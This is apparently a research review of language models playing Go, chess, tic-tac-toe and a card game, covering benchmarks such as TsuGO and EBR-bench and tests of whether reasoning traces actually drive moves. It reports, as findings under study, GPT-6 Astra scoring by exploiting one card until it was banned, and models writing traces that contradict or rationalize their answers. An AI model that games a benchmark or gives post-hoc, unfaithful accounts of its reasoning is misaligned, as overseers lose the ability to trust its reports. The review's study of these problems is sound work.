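A whole game of Go mixes local fighting with judgement about the entire board, while tsumego test only the fighting. A group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, known as eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A typical problem asks Black to find the one move that secures a second eye, or that prevents White from making one. The move has to work against White's best reply, so a solver who doesn't recognize the shape has to search.

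*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 600 such problems, split equally into easy, medium and hard. The reference solutions average 2.8 moves for the easy problems, 6.6 for the medium and 11.9 for the hard, and the longest hard solution is 37 moves. The team kept only problems with a local solution and a definite set of correct first moves.

Each problem comes in two versions. In one, the model chooses from four candidate first moves, and the three wrong ones lie close to the right one. In the other, it may name any point on the board. Only the first move is scored. The prompts ask every model to think step by step, so even the non-thinking models write some reasoning. The comparison is therefore between long and short reasoning traces.

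Each cell gives the score with four candidates, then with an open choice:

| Player | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking* | | | |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0% → 27.8% | 28.4% → 11.0% | 34.0% → 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.0% → 15.8% | 25.0% → 8.8% | 32.0% → 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 34.2% → 10.0% | 23.0% → 4.6% | 30.2% → 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.7% → 13.3% | 22.0% → 7.3% | 26.3% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% → 17.0% | 26.3% → 8.3% | 33.7% → 5.3% |
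| *Non-thinking* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% → 16.0% | 24.0% → 7.0% | 32.0% → 6.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.0% → 2.4% | 23.0% → 1.0% | 28.8% → 1.8% |
| *Closed models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 40.0% → 21.0% | 33.0% → 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0% → 23.0% | 29.0% → 4.0% | 29.0% → 5.0% |
| *Search programs* | | | |
| Unguided search | 33.0% → 5.0% | 32.0% → 1.0% | 22.0% → 1.0% |
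| KataGo | 97.0% → 49.0% | 75.0% → 46.0% | 58.0% → 43.0% |

The thinking models do better on average than the two non-thinking ones, but most of that difference comes from GLM-4.6V's very low scores when it isn't given candidate moves. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which come from the same company, score about the same even though R1 writes far more. R1 averages 30.8% with candidate moves and 10.2% without, using roughly 11,000 to 15,000 tokens per problem. V3.2 averages 31.8% and 9.8%, using between 2,000 and 3,000. V3.2 is newer, which may hide some benefit from R1's longer traces, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

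Reasoning length doesn't explain the differences among the thinking models either. On hard problems with an open choice, Kimi-K2.5 wrote about 32,000 tokens and solved 4.4%, while MiniMax-M2.5 wrote 12,500 and solved 6.3%. Bai and colleagues didn't run any model at several effort settings, so more thinking might still help a particular model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the strongest language model on easy problems. Its score fell from 80.0% on easy problems with candidate moves to 19.0% on hard problems without them, mostly because of the difficulty. With candidates, it scored only 33.0% on hard problems, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, while it still scored 65.0% on easy problems without candidates. Every other language model lost at least a quarter of its score on easy problems when the candidates were removed, and most lost more than half. These models can sometimes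 recognize a good move among the candidates but seldom find it themselves.

Reading the board is part of the difficulty in Go too. Bai and colleagues report separate image-input scores for four models, and all four did worse with an image than with a list of coordinates on easy problems with an open choice. In a small side test with ten problems per model and no written reasoning, the models gave equivalent answers only 60% of the time when the board was rotated by 180 degrees.

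### From trace to search tree

Bai and colleagues also studied how the models used their reasoning by having Gemini 2.5 Pro convert each trace into a tree. The starting position is the root, each first move analysed in the trace begins a branch, and later moves and replies extend it. A judgement such as "Black lives" ends a line of play. Two experts checked 300 of these conversions, and 93% to 98% passed, depending on the property being checked.

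From the tree they compute a score called Search Efficiency:

Search Efficiency = 100 × (0.5 × (1 − SWR) + 0.3 × SFH + 0.2 × (1 − SCR))

- SWR, the search waste ratio, is the share of the tree that lies under wrong first moves.
- SFH, search first hit, is 1 if the trace examines the correct first move before any other, and 0 otherwise.
- SCR, search correct rank, reflects how late the correct move appears. It is the number of candidates examined earlier, divided by the number of candidates in all, or 1 if the correct move never appears.

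Suppose a trace examines three first moves, with 6 nodes of the tree under a wrong move, then 10 under the correct one, then 4 under another wrong move. Half of the 20 nodes are under wrong moves, so SWR is 0.5. The correct move isn't first, so SFH is 0. One of the three candidates comes before it, so SCR is 1/3. The score is 100 × (0.25 + 0 + 0.133), or about 38. The same analysis with the correct move first would score 75.

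The measure therefore depends heavily on the order in which a solver considers moves. A solver who examined the four given candidates in random order, gave each the same attention and always chose correctly would have an average Search Efficiency of only 32.5. The measure rewards considering the right move early, which is valuable when there are 250 possible moves, but it penalizes careful comparison when there are only four.

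That figure of 32.5 is also a useful baseline. On hard problems with four candidates, the seven open models all scored between 31.3 and 34.3. The correct move received hardly more attention in their traces than it would have under an even split. The models may have worked through the options in the order listed. When they could choose any move, the five thinking models among them spent 92% to 97% of their trees on wrong first moves. The search seems more directed on easy problems, where Kimi-K2.5 scored 39.9 with candidates and 26.4 without.

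Bai and colleagues report that Search Efficiency correlates with accuracy at 0.91 and accuracy per token tracks it less closely. They conclude that failures come largely from poor allocation of effort. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trace that proposes the correct move early and analyses it at length will usually end by choosing it, regardless of why the model proposed it. Both numbers also fall when the candidates are removed. The trees describe what a model wrote. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) removes branches to see whether the answer changes, but Bai and colleagues didn't run this test.

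Among the wrong answers reviewed, the most common failures were never trying the correct move, accepting a line that the opponent could refute, and losing track of coordinates or stones partway through a variation. Losing track in this way can make even a well-organized search worthless.

### Comparison with search programs

Both search programs in the table, KataGo and an unguided program, had a budget of 200 simulated lines per problem, but the unguided program starts with no preference among moves. On problems with four candidate moves, most language models scored about the same as the unguided program. When any move was allowed, the unguided program spread its 200 lines over dozens of first moves and solved almost nothing. All the language models except GLM-4.6V did clearly better than that on easy problems, so they have some ability to pick out promising moves.

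KataGo was far ahead of every language model when it had four candidate moves to choose from. With an open choice on easy problems, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 65.0% and KataGo only 49.0%. This is probably due more to the test than to Gemini's ability. KataGo plays to win the whole game, and when the board is empty outside one corner, the best move may be outside that corner. KataGo solved 97.0% of the easy problems when given four candidates, which fits this explanation because it shows that KataGo can solve them.

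LoGos may have the same tendency. When Bai and colleagues gave it the first problem in the set, where P15 and N14 are both correct, it answered R4 and discussed the overall position. They found that it often played elsewhere, and left LoGos out of the results. It learned from whole games, in a different prompt format, so these answers don't show how well it reads a local fight.

Gemini's Search Efficiency also needs caution, because Google's models expose only summaries of their reasoning and Bai and colleagues had to build the trees from those. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.6 on easy problems with an open choice, far above Kimi-K2.5's 26.4, but the summaries may well leave out false starts, which would raise the score without any difference in the search. Its trees for these problems have about 10 nodes on average, compared with 25 for Kimi. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the summaries and is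 the best evidence so far that a general model can solve Go problems without help. TsuGO may understate what current models can do, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 333 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Game Arena's chess ratings by November 2026.

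## Does the benefit extend to unfamiliar positions and games?

Training data for language models probably includes much of the chess and Go material recorded over the centuries, so a thinking model may find good moves by remembering them. For example, it may write in its trace that the opening is the Ruy López and that Black usually advances a pawn to a6. Writing this helps the model recall a known move but involves no calculation. As Ciancarini and Pareschi note, apparent chess knowledge may be a transferable skill or a set of patterns from training. If it is mostly patterns, longer thinking may only improve recall.

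For *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), Ethan Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that produces no reasoning trace, on 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves. It found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from a set of puzzles with mate in one to three moves. On puzzles covering 20 themes, it also beat C1-4B, the much larger model that learned from written explanations. KinGPT didn't simply look up the answers, because Tang had removed the test positions from its main training data. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. KinGPT's result shows that such puzzles don't require written calculation, though C1-4B may still use it.

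Researchers can make recall less useful by setting up positions unlike those in recorded games, by changing or disguising the rules, or by choosing a game that few people have written about. If thinking only improves recall, its benefit should shrink as the material becomes less familiar. If the model calculates in its trace, the benefit should persist and may even grow, because calculation adds little when the model can already recall a good move. Recall and calculation are hard to separate completely, because general habits such as taking undefended pieces work in almost any position.

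### Positions far from known play

Pleiss and colleagues designed their three groups of chess positions to test this. The first group contains well-known openings, each of which has occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. The second contains positions absent from the database, reached by ten random legal moves from each side. Positions in the third group have up to ten pieces per side besides the kings.

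Each cell shows GPT-5's result at minimal effort, then at moderate effort, with losses in centipawns. The figures use the moves GPT-5 gave in UCI notation, so they differ slightly from the main analysis.

| Positions | Legal-move rate | Average loss, illegal moves counted as 1,000 | Average loss, legal moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 97.0% → 100% | 56 → 9 | 26 → 9 |
| Random legal play | 79.0% → 100% | 441 → 70 | 292 → 70 |
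| Randomly placed pieces | 35.0% → 87.6% | 838 → 287 | 537 → 186 |

Whether thinking helped GPT-5 more in familiar or unfamiliar positions depends on the measure, as with the gains per token. Thinking reduced the loss per move by 551 centipawns with randomly placed pieces, the least familiar positions, and by only 46 in the openings. But it removed a smaller share of the original loss with randomly placed pieces, 66%, compared with 83% and 84% in the other two groups. Pleiss and colleagues prefer the proportional measure and conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized.

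That conclusion seems too strong, because the proportional benefit was no smaller in unfamiliar positions when only legal moves were counted. The loss fell by 65% in the openings, 76% after random play and 65% with randomly placed pieces. The last figure may be skewed, since at minimal effort GPT-5 found a legal move in only 175 of the 500 positions with randomly placed pieces, and those may have been easier. But the results after random play also count against pure recall. GPT-5 can hardly have remembered those exact positions, yet thinking eliminated its illegal moves and reduced the loss from its legal ones.

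Most of the remaining illegal moves came when the model had to notice and answer a check. The side to move was in check in 54% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, compared with 0.4% of the openings. At moderate effort, GPT-5 chose an illegal move in 21.9% of the positions with check but in only 0.9% of those without. Unfamiliar piece placement alone therefore didn't stop a thinking model from following the rules.

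Two published examples suggest that thinking can help in different ways. In a Ruy López position, GPT-5 played a known but inferior reply at minimal effort and the usual pawn move to a6 at moderate effort, which fits the recall objection. In a position with randomly placed pieces, it did not respond to a check at minimal effort. At moderate effort it followed the rules and answered the check with a legal capture, but it did not look far enough ahead to find a queen check that would stop its own pawn from promoting.

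The three groups may also differ in difficulty, regardless of what a player remembers. Leela, which learned by playing itself and had two seconds to search, lost an average of 4 centipawns in its best group and 54 in its worst. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. They also note that randomly placed pieces mostly test tactics, because the pawn structures that guide long-term plans are missing. The gain from thinking in these positions is therefore evidence of short-range calculation, and we can infer little about strategy from it.

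### Changed and disguised rules

Memory of normal chess can hurt a model's performance when the rules change. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tests whether a language model can tell if a four-move opening is legal after the knights and bishops have swapped starting squares. Every opening is legal under either the normal or the swapped arrangement, but not both, so a model that answered from its memory of normal chess would get every question about the swapped version wrong. The test predates thinking models and concerns the rules rather than the choice of moves. A more direct test would have one model play from shuffled starting positions with thinking on and off, but no such study seems to exist yet.

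In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe while keeping the underlying game the same. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a 3 × 3 grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so each position matches one in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Another version adds 5 to every number and makes the target 30. A third turns the number game into a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

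Nine models, mostly at high reasoning effort, played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý counted how often a model chose an optimal move, leaving out positions where every move was optimal. The models averaged 94.9% in ordinary tic-tac-toe, 97.2% in the number game, 93.8% with the larger numbers and 89.0% in the story. The average error rate in the story was about twice that of the ordinary game, although Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged. Most of the increase came from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which fell from 95.6% to 70.3%, and Qwen 3.5, which fell from 94.9% to 72.1%.

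A model that recognizes the disguised game can still recall good moves, and summaries of the traces often mention tic-tac-toe. The most useful case is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with the larger numbers, where the model named the game in only 25.6% of its traces but played optimally 99.1% of the time. This suggests that it could work out good moves from the new rules, though it could have recognized the game without naming it. All nine models also wrote 1.5 to 4.4 times as much for the story as for the ordinary game, probably in part to translate the story into something they could play.

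The team varied reasoning effort for two models, but only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Each cell gives the share of optimal moves and the average number of tokens per move:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 73.1% (1,055) | 84.3% (3,527) | 88.0% (7,248) |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.8% (351) | 88.7% (763) | 92.2% (1,899) |

Going from low to high reasoning effort cut GPT-5 nano's errors in tic-tac-toe by more than half and GPT-5 mini's by two-thirds. The small difference between medium and high effort could be chance. Tic-tac-toe is a very familiar game, so better recall could explain these gains. Repeating the experiment with the disguised versions would show whether the models need long traces for unfamiliar rules.

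Models can also combine recall with calculation. Rada and Lisý also tested Nim, a game in which players remove stones from piles and a known formula identifies the winning moves. The models usually played Nim better than tic-tac-toe, and the disguises made little difference to most of them. A model that recalls the formula still has to apply it to the current piles, and written steps are well suited to that.

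### Other board games

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* provides the best comparison of the same model at different effort levels in a less familiar game. The game is four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, where players may place a piece on any empty square. The researchers chose it because it probably appears much less often in training data than chess or Go. They entered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at both medium and high effort in a tournament with 27 entries, each of which played 104 games, four against every other entry. The high-effort version considered more moves in its traces and won more often. This is good evidence that longer thinking can help outside the best-documented games, although it covers only one model and doesn't include a setting without thinking.

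New games are a stricter test because nobody has played them before. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) had language models play 126 generated games, 30 times each, against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning. Non-thinking models won between 7% and 9% of their games, while thinking models such as o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won between 31% and 36%. The prompt listed the legal moves, so the thinking models' lead can't come from knowing which moves are legal. As in LLM Chess, however, the two groups contain different models, so the thinking models may have been better at understanding new rules for reasons unrelated to their reasoning traces.

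Thinking doesn't guarantee competent play even in a well-known game. Rada and Lisý tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 on Connect Four. Each model won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random, then lost all ten against a search program that used 5,000 simulations per move. The models made about 10 moves on average in the games they lost. Rada and Lisý argue that the models went wrong in the opening, because perfect play lasts until move 41, but a quick loss could equally come from overlooking a simple threat a few moves later. With ten games per model against each opponent and no run without thinking, the experiment doesn't show how much thinking helped.

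In 2024, researchers mostly studied written reasoning in games by asking ordinary models to think step by step. *GameBench* (2024), for example, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without such prompts, which didn't always help much. *LLM-Gomoku* (Hui Wang, 2025) tried them with DeepSeek-V2.5, a non-thinking model from 2024, in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. Against an AlphaZero program, the model lasted an average of 6 moves with step-by-step prompting and 5 with three worked examples. These averages come from only eight games, so the difference means little. With either method, the model couldn't reliably complete games because it kept choosing occupied squares.

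Thinking models have since made such prompts less important. Raising their reasoning effort measurably improves their play in tic-tac-toe and four-in-a-row, as it does in chess, so the Gomoku result is a poor guide to what thinking models can do.

### Learning an obscure game by playing it

In all these tests, the model is given the rules and has to play well at once. People usually get better at an unfamiliar game by playing it repeatedly, and Epoch AI built a benchmark to find out whether language models do too. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Few people have written about how to play it well, and it requires little spatial reasoning. The player builds a deck beforehand, then makes decisions over five in-game days, which takes an experienced person two to four hours.

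A model normally plays this segment ten times. The first eight are for learning, and its score, out of 21 objectives, is the better of the last two. The model has the rulebook and can look up cards. The system periodically condenses the conversation because it grows too long to keep in full, so the model has to write notes to preserve specific lessons.

In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. Much of the problem was poor short-term planning. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way and a random player 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. A strategy guide written by an experienced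 player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

Within months, however, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to the report summaries on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Earlier models had used the card without discovering all it could do, though the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning that the benchmark was meant to test. It now reports that the leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. The human results come from 13 people who completed the experiment under similar conditions, one of whom scored 21.

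The models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it has only two, both of which count. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra playthroughs in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3.

Neither the launch report nor the benchmark's page compares a model at different effort settings, so EBR-bench doesn't show whether longer thinking before each move helps. In July, Epoch AI took the flat scores as a sign that more computation doesn't overcome every weakness, but the additional computation went into replaying the game rather than analysing a single decision for longer. How a model retains information also affects its score. Condensing the conversation more often raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points,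 or nearly 3 objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points.

Results from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, also suggest that models do better when they can keep their earlier reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues note that the best models scored below 1% when the test came out. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% with a system that preserves its reasoning between turns, compared with 62.7% in the standard set-up. The model also needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher-scoring system also condenses long conversations, so preserved reasoning may account for only part of the 37-point difference.

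## Is a reasoning trace evidence of planning?

A reasoning trace is weak evidence of planning unless someone also tests whether it affects the model's answer. A model can write something that looks like a plan after it has in effect chosen its move, and it can find good moves while writing analysis that doesn't support them. The most useful experiments change the trace and check whether the answer changes too. Researchers have run many of these on mathematics and exam questions, but very few on games.

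### Three claims about one trace

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on b2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's move, and a model writes:

> Moving the pawn to h3 would be safe but slow. If White's rook goes to a8 with check, Black can only block by moving a rook to b8, and White then captures it with checkmate. So the rook goes to a8.

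This trace compares two moves and follows one of them through Black's reply. A reader can judge whether that reads like planning, and an engine can check whether the analysis is correct. But neither can tell from the text alone whether the trace caused the move, that is, whether the model would have played something else without it.

Each claim can be true when the other two are false. Here are three other traces that might come before the same rook move. The last column is stipulated because it can't be inferred from the wording of the traces.

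| Trace | Reads like planning? | Correct? | Caused the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pawn move is slow. After the rook check Black blocks with a bishop, and White's queen gives mate." | Yes | No, the board has no bishop or queen | No, the model would have given the check anyway |
| "The pawns on f7, g7 and h7 hem in Black's king." | No | Yes | No, the model would have given the check anyway |
| "Black has no pieces left, so any check wins." | No | No, Black has a rook | Yes, the model would otherwise have moved the pawn |

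The last trace leads the model to White's only check, which happens to win. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) shows formally how a thought can help in this way. In its simplest example, an agent in a corridor of ten positions has a habit of walking away from the goal in one of its two "thought states" and towards it in the other. After one round of training, the agent learns to switch to the better thought state before it moves, without ever predicting where a step will lead. After ten rounds, it walks straight to the goal without switching. The paper proves that training will introduce such a switch only where the new habits are worth more than the old ones.

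A chess trace could work the same way. Writing "back-rank mate" might steer a model towards moves it associates with that pattern, even if the model follows no line of play. So a trace can improve a move without being a plan. It counts as planning only if the improvement comes from comparing moves and replies.

Fluent chess analysis is also easy to produce. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade five models' explanations from 1 to 5 on structure (whether the text considers reasonable alternatives and critical lines) and concepts (whether it uses chess ideas correctly).

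| Model | Rating | Structure | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 514 (lost all 32 games) | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

C1-4B lost every game but wrote more fluently than Queen, which was by far the strongest player. Scores for structure match playing strength a little better than scores for fluency do, but they don't separate Queen from two models rated about 500 and 600 points lower. The model that judged the explanations was also one of the contestants, and it gave its own explanations the top marks for concepts and fluency.

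### What counts as evidence of planning

Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 by the parts of strategic reasoning each study examined. They assigned a study to a category only if it had directly tested or measured that part, so calling a system a reasoner was not enough. A study can appear in several categories.

| Part of the process | What it involves | All 84 studies | 28 studies of language models |
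|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate moves | Generating or ranking options before comparing them closely | 12 | 4 |
| Look-ahead | Exploring concrete continuations | 24 | 10 |
| Plan formation | Building or comparing longer plans that organise several moves | 17 | 8 |
| Choice of move | Selecting a move or plan | 63 | 19 |
| Explanation | Giving an account that people can understand | 9 | 6 |
| Reflection and revision | Judging confidence or errors, and whether to think again | 10 | 3 |

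Only six of the 84 studies tested whether explanations were correct or useful, and five tested whether they were faithful. These counts measure how often researchers tested explanations, not what they found, and no second person independently coded the studies. Even so, most of the research clearly measures the choice of move, which is easiest to grade.

Ciancarini and Pareschi also separate behavioural evidence, which comes from what a system does, from internal evidence, which comes from inspecting its computation. The look-ahead that researchers found in Leela's activations is internal evidence. A reasoning trace is behavioural evidence because it is output, just as a move is, even though it can look like a view of the computation. The search trees that the TsuGO team built from traces about Go problems are also behavioural evidence. Google's remark about strategic ideas in Gemini's displayed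 thoughts supports only the claim that those thoughts read like planning.

Behavioural evidence can still be strong if it covers more than the final move. In the rook example, an experimenter could check whether the model proposes h3 as well as the check, predicts the block on b8, and then makes the planned capture. To test whether the model revises its plan, the experimenter could add a black bishop on d6, which guards b8. Black could then recapture, so a model that really examines replies should notice that the mate no longer works.

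### Equally good moves from very different traces

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained models to the same standard of play while giving them very different incentives for their traces. Each model first learned by imitating 10,000 artificial traces that examined Stockfish's top three moves in a fixed format. For each move, the trace showed whether the move captured a piece or gave check or mate, followed by a likely continuation, an advantage in pawns and a chance of winning. The trace ended with the move that had the best chance of winning.

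Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles followed, in two versions. One rewarded the correct format and the quality of the chosen move, as graded by the searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. The other, called Verifiable Process Supervision or VPS, added a reward for the trace:

total reward = format + move quality + reasoning

The reasoning reward is a weighted average of seven checks. A program extracts each statement from the trace and compares it with the rules or with Stockfish's analysis. A stated chance of winning scores 1 if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's, about 0.51 if it is 5 points off, and 0 if it is 10 or more points off. A predicted line must begin with the move under analysis, which adds nothing to the score. The next four moves add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn, until one differs from the engine's. The last check, consistency, is whether the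 model plays the move it gave the best chance of winning.

The weights change during training to favour whatever the model does worst. Models learned to recognise checks, so the weight for that skill fell to its minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps. Predicting the engine's line remained hard, and its weight grew to 0.24.

These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had earlier learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces:

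| Measure | Imitation only | Reward for the move | Reward for the move and trace (VPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the best move | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Estimated rating | 996 | 1670 | 1744 |
| Engine's top moves that the trace considers | 22.6% | 38.5% | 50.8% |
| Average error in stated chance of winning | 34.6 points | 73.2 points | 28.6 points |
| Predicted moves that match the engine's line | 34.1% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
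| Describes captures correctly | 46.3% | 12.0% | 52.3% |
| Plays the move it rated highest | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |

The two versions of reinforcement learning produced almost the same move accuracy, 54.1% when only the model's moves earned rewards and 54.5% under VPS. Consistency was 31.2% in the first version and 98.5% under VPS. The model was already consistent after imitation, so it lost most of its consistency in the first version and kept it under VPS.

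This greatly weakens the inference from a good move to a sound trace. Suppose someone picks one of the two trained models at random and reports only that it found the best move. The odds that it was the consistent model rise from even to about 1.007 to 1 (0.545 divided by 0.541), so the move is almost no evidence about the trace. The result also fits the trace from the post-training study in which the model discussed the king and then answered with an unrelated pawn move.

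Kim and colleagues say that nearly 70% of the move-only model's answers contradict its own analysis. That may be too strong, because a missing estimate counts as an error of 100 points, and the average error of 73 points suggests that many estimates were missing. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the move-only reward found 54.6% of best moves, but its average error was 100 points and its consistency was zero, so it had apparently stopped giving usable estimates. Omitting an estimate is a different fault from contradicting one, although in either case the trace doesn't support the move.

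The VPS traces are also better described as consistent than as sound. A model can reliably pick its highest estimate even when most of its estimates are wrong. The estimates in these traces were still off by almost 29 points on average, and the traces described captures correctly only about half the time.

The fixed format does not seem to explain the move-only model's poor traces, because Kim and colleagues found a similar problem without it. They trained other copies with no imitation stage, which let them write freely, and had three language models rate the traces. With both methods at 53.9% accuracy, the free traces averaged 2.27 out of 5 for quality and the VPS traces 3.27. In mathematics, a small model solved 76.0% of problems when rewarded for answers alone and 76.3% with VPS, but its answers matched its own reasoning 62.1% of the time with answer-only rewards and 88.9% with VPS.

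### How researchers test whether a trace matters

A causal test changes the trace but keeps the problem the same. In the rook example, an experimenter could stop the model after its sentence about the pawn and make it answer immediately. They could also insert a false step, such as "Black's king escapes to h7", and let the model continue, or replace the whole trace with one about another position. If the model still plays the rook to a8 every time, the original trace probably had little effect on the move.

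Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut off the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at successive points and forced the model to answer. They also trained a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations, and used another language model to judge whether the partial trace had indicated an answer yet. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers and the probe were highly accurate from early in the trace, long before the other language model could find an answer in the text. On hard graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

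Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the forced answers and the reader gained accuracy over the course of the trace. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as quickly as the model reaches it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the hard ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so the size of the gap between recall and hard questions depends on the model. These experiments didn't include chess, where traces may similarly matter less for a familiar opening move than for an unfamiliar tactical position.

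Other studies find that models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. It typically jumped to a high level, often in a single step, and stayed there. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. Those figures probably overstate how much of the text was unnecessary, since a model can reach an answer by chance, abandon it and come back to it.

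Text that a model writes after choosing a move may still be a real check of that move. A careful chess player picks a move and then checks it for blunders, and the check is real even when it finds none. To test whether the model is really checking, an experimenter has to give it a blunder to find.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did roughly this with nine open thinking models. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and unrelated text into the models' own traces at five points, then let the models continue. The models usually still reached the right answer. Changes near the start did more damage, and larger models recovered better.

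A model that recovers may have ignored the inserted text, or it may have read the text, noticed the problem and corrected it. Two details favour the second explanation. Irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes made traces more than three times as long, which would be odd if the models ignored them. Models also recovered more often when they wrote expressions of doubt such as "wait". When the researchers paraphrased the traces in a way that kept the meaning but removed many of these expressions, accuracy fell, so the wording itself apparently helps. However, every model could already solve all the test problems, so the results may not hold for problems at the edge of a model's ability.

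If changing the conclusion of a reasoning trace changes a model's answer, the model may be copying that conclusion rather than reasoning from the trace, at least if it is a smaller model. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model read worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia had removed that line. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. When correct working ended in a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%.

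Researchers can also intervene before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking models decide whether to call an outside tool. A simple probe could predict the decision from activations with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any of its trace. Shifting the activations towards the opposite decision flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the traces then often justified the new decision. This is direct evidence that a model can decide first and write its reasons afterwards. But deciding whether to call a tool is much simpler than choosing among 30 chess moves, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a thinking model's chess moves.

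### Causal tests on game moves

Kim and colleagues ran two causal tests on chess traces. In one they replaced the move named in the conclusion with another candidate, and in the other they changed which candidate had the highest stated chance of winning. These are the shares of positions in which the final move changed:

| Change to the trace | Reward for the move | VPS |
|---|---|---|
| A different move in the conclusion | 57.8% | 83.6% |
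| A different order of winning chances | 41.5% | 93.6% |

Garcia's objection applies to the first test, since a model that copies the last move it reads would also change its answer. The second test is more informative because it alters numbers that come before the conclusion. In the VPS model, those numbers nearly always determine the move, which makes this one of the clearest cases of written content controlling play. Training also rewarded this consistency, which means playing the move with the highest number.

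The model's estimates show planning only if they also depend on the lines of play written beside them. Kim and colleagues didn't test this. An experimenter could change Black's reply in one line, so that a winning capture becomes a losing one, and see whether the model lowers its estimate for the capture. If the estimate stays the same, the model probably got it by recognising the position rather than by using the written line.

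The move-only model changed its answer in 41.5% and 57.8% of positions, so a trace that doesn't properly support a move can still influence which move the model chooses. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the answer changes when a model continues from an unaltered trace, which would help separate the effect of altering the trace from ordinary variation.

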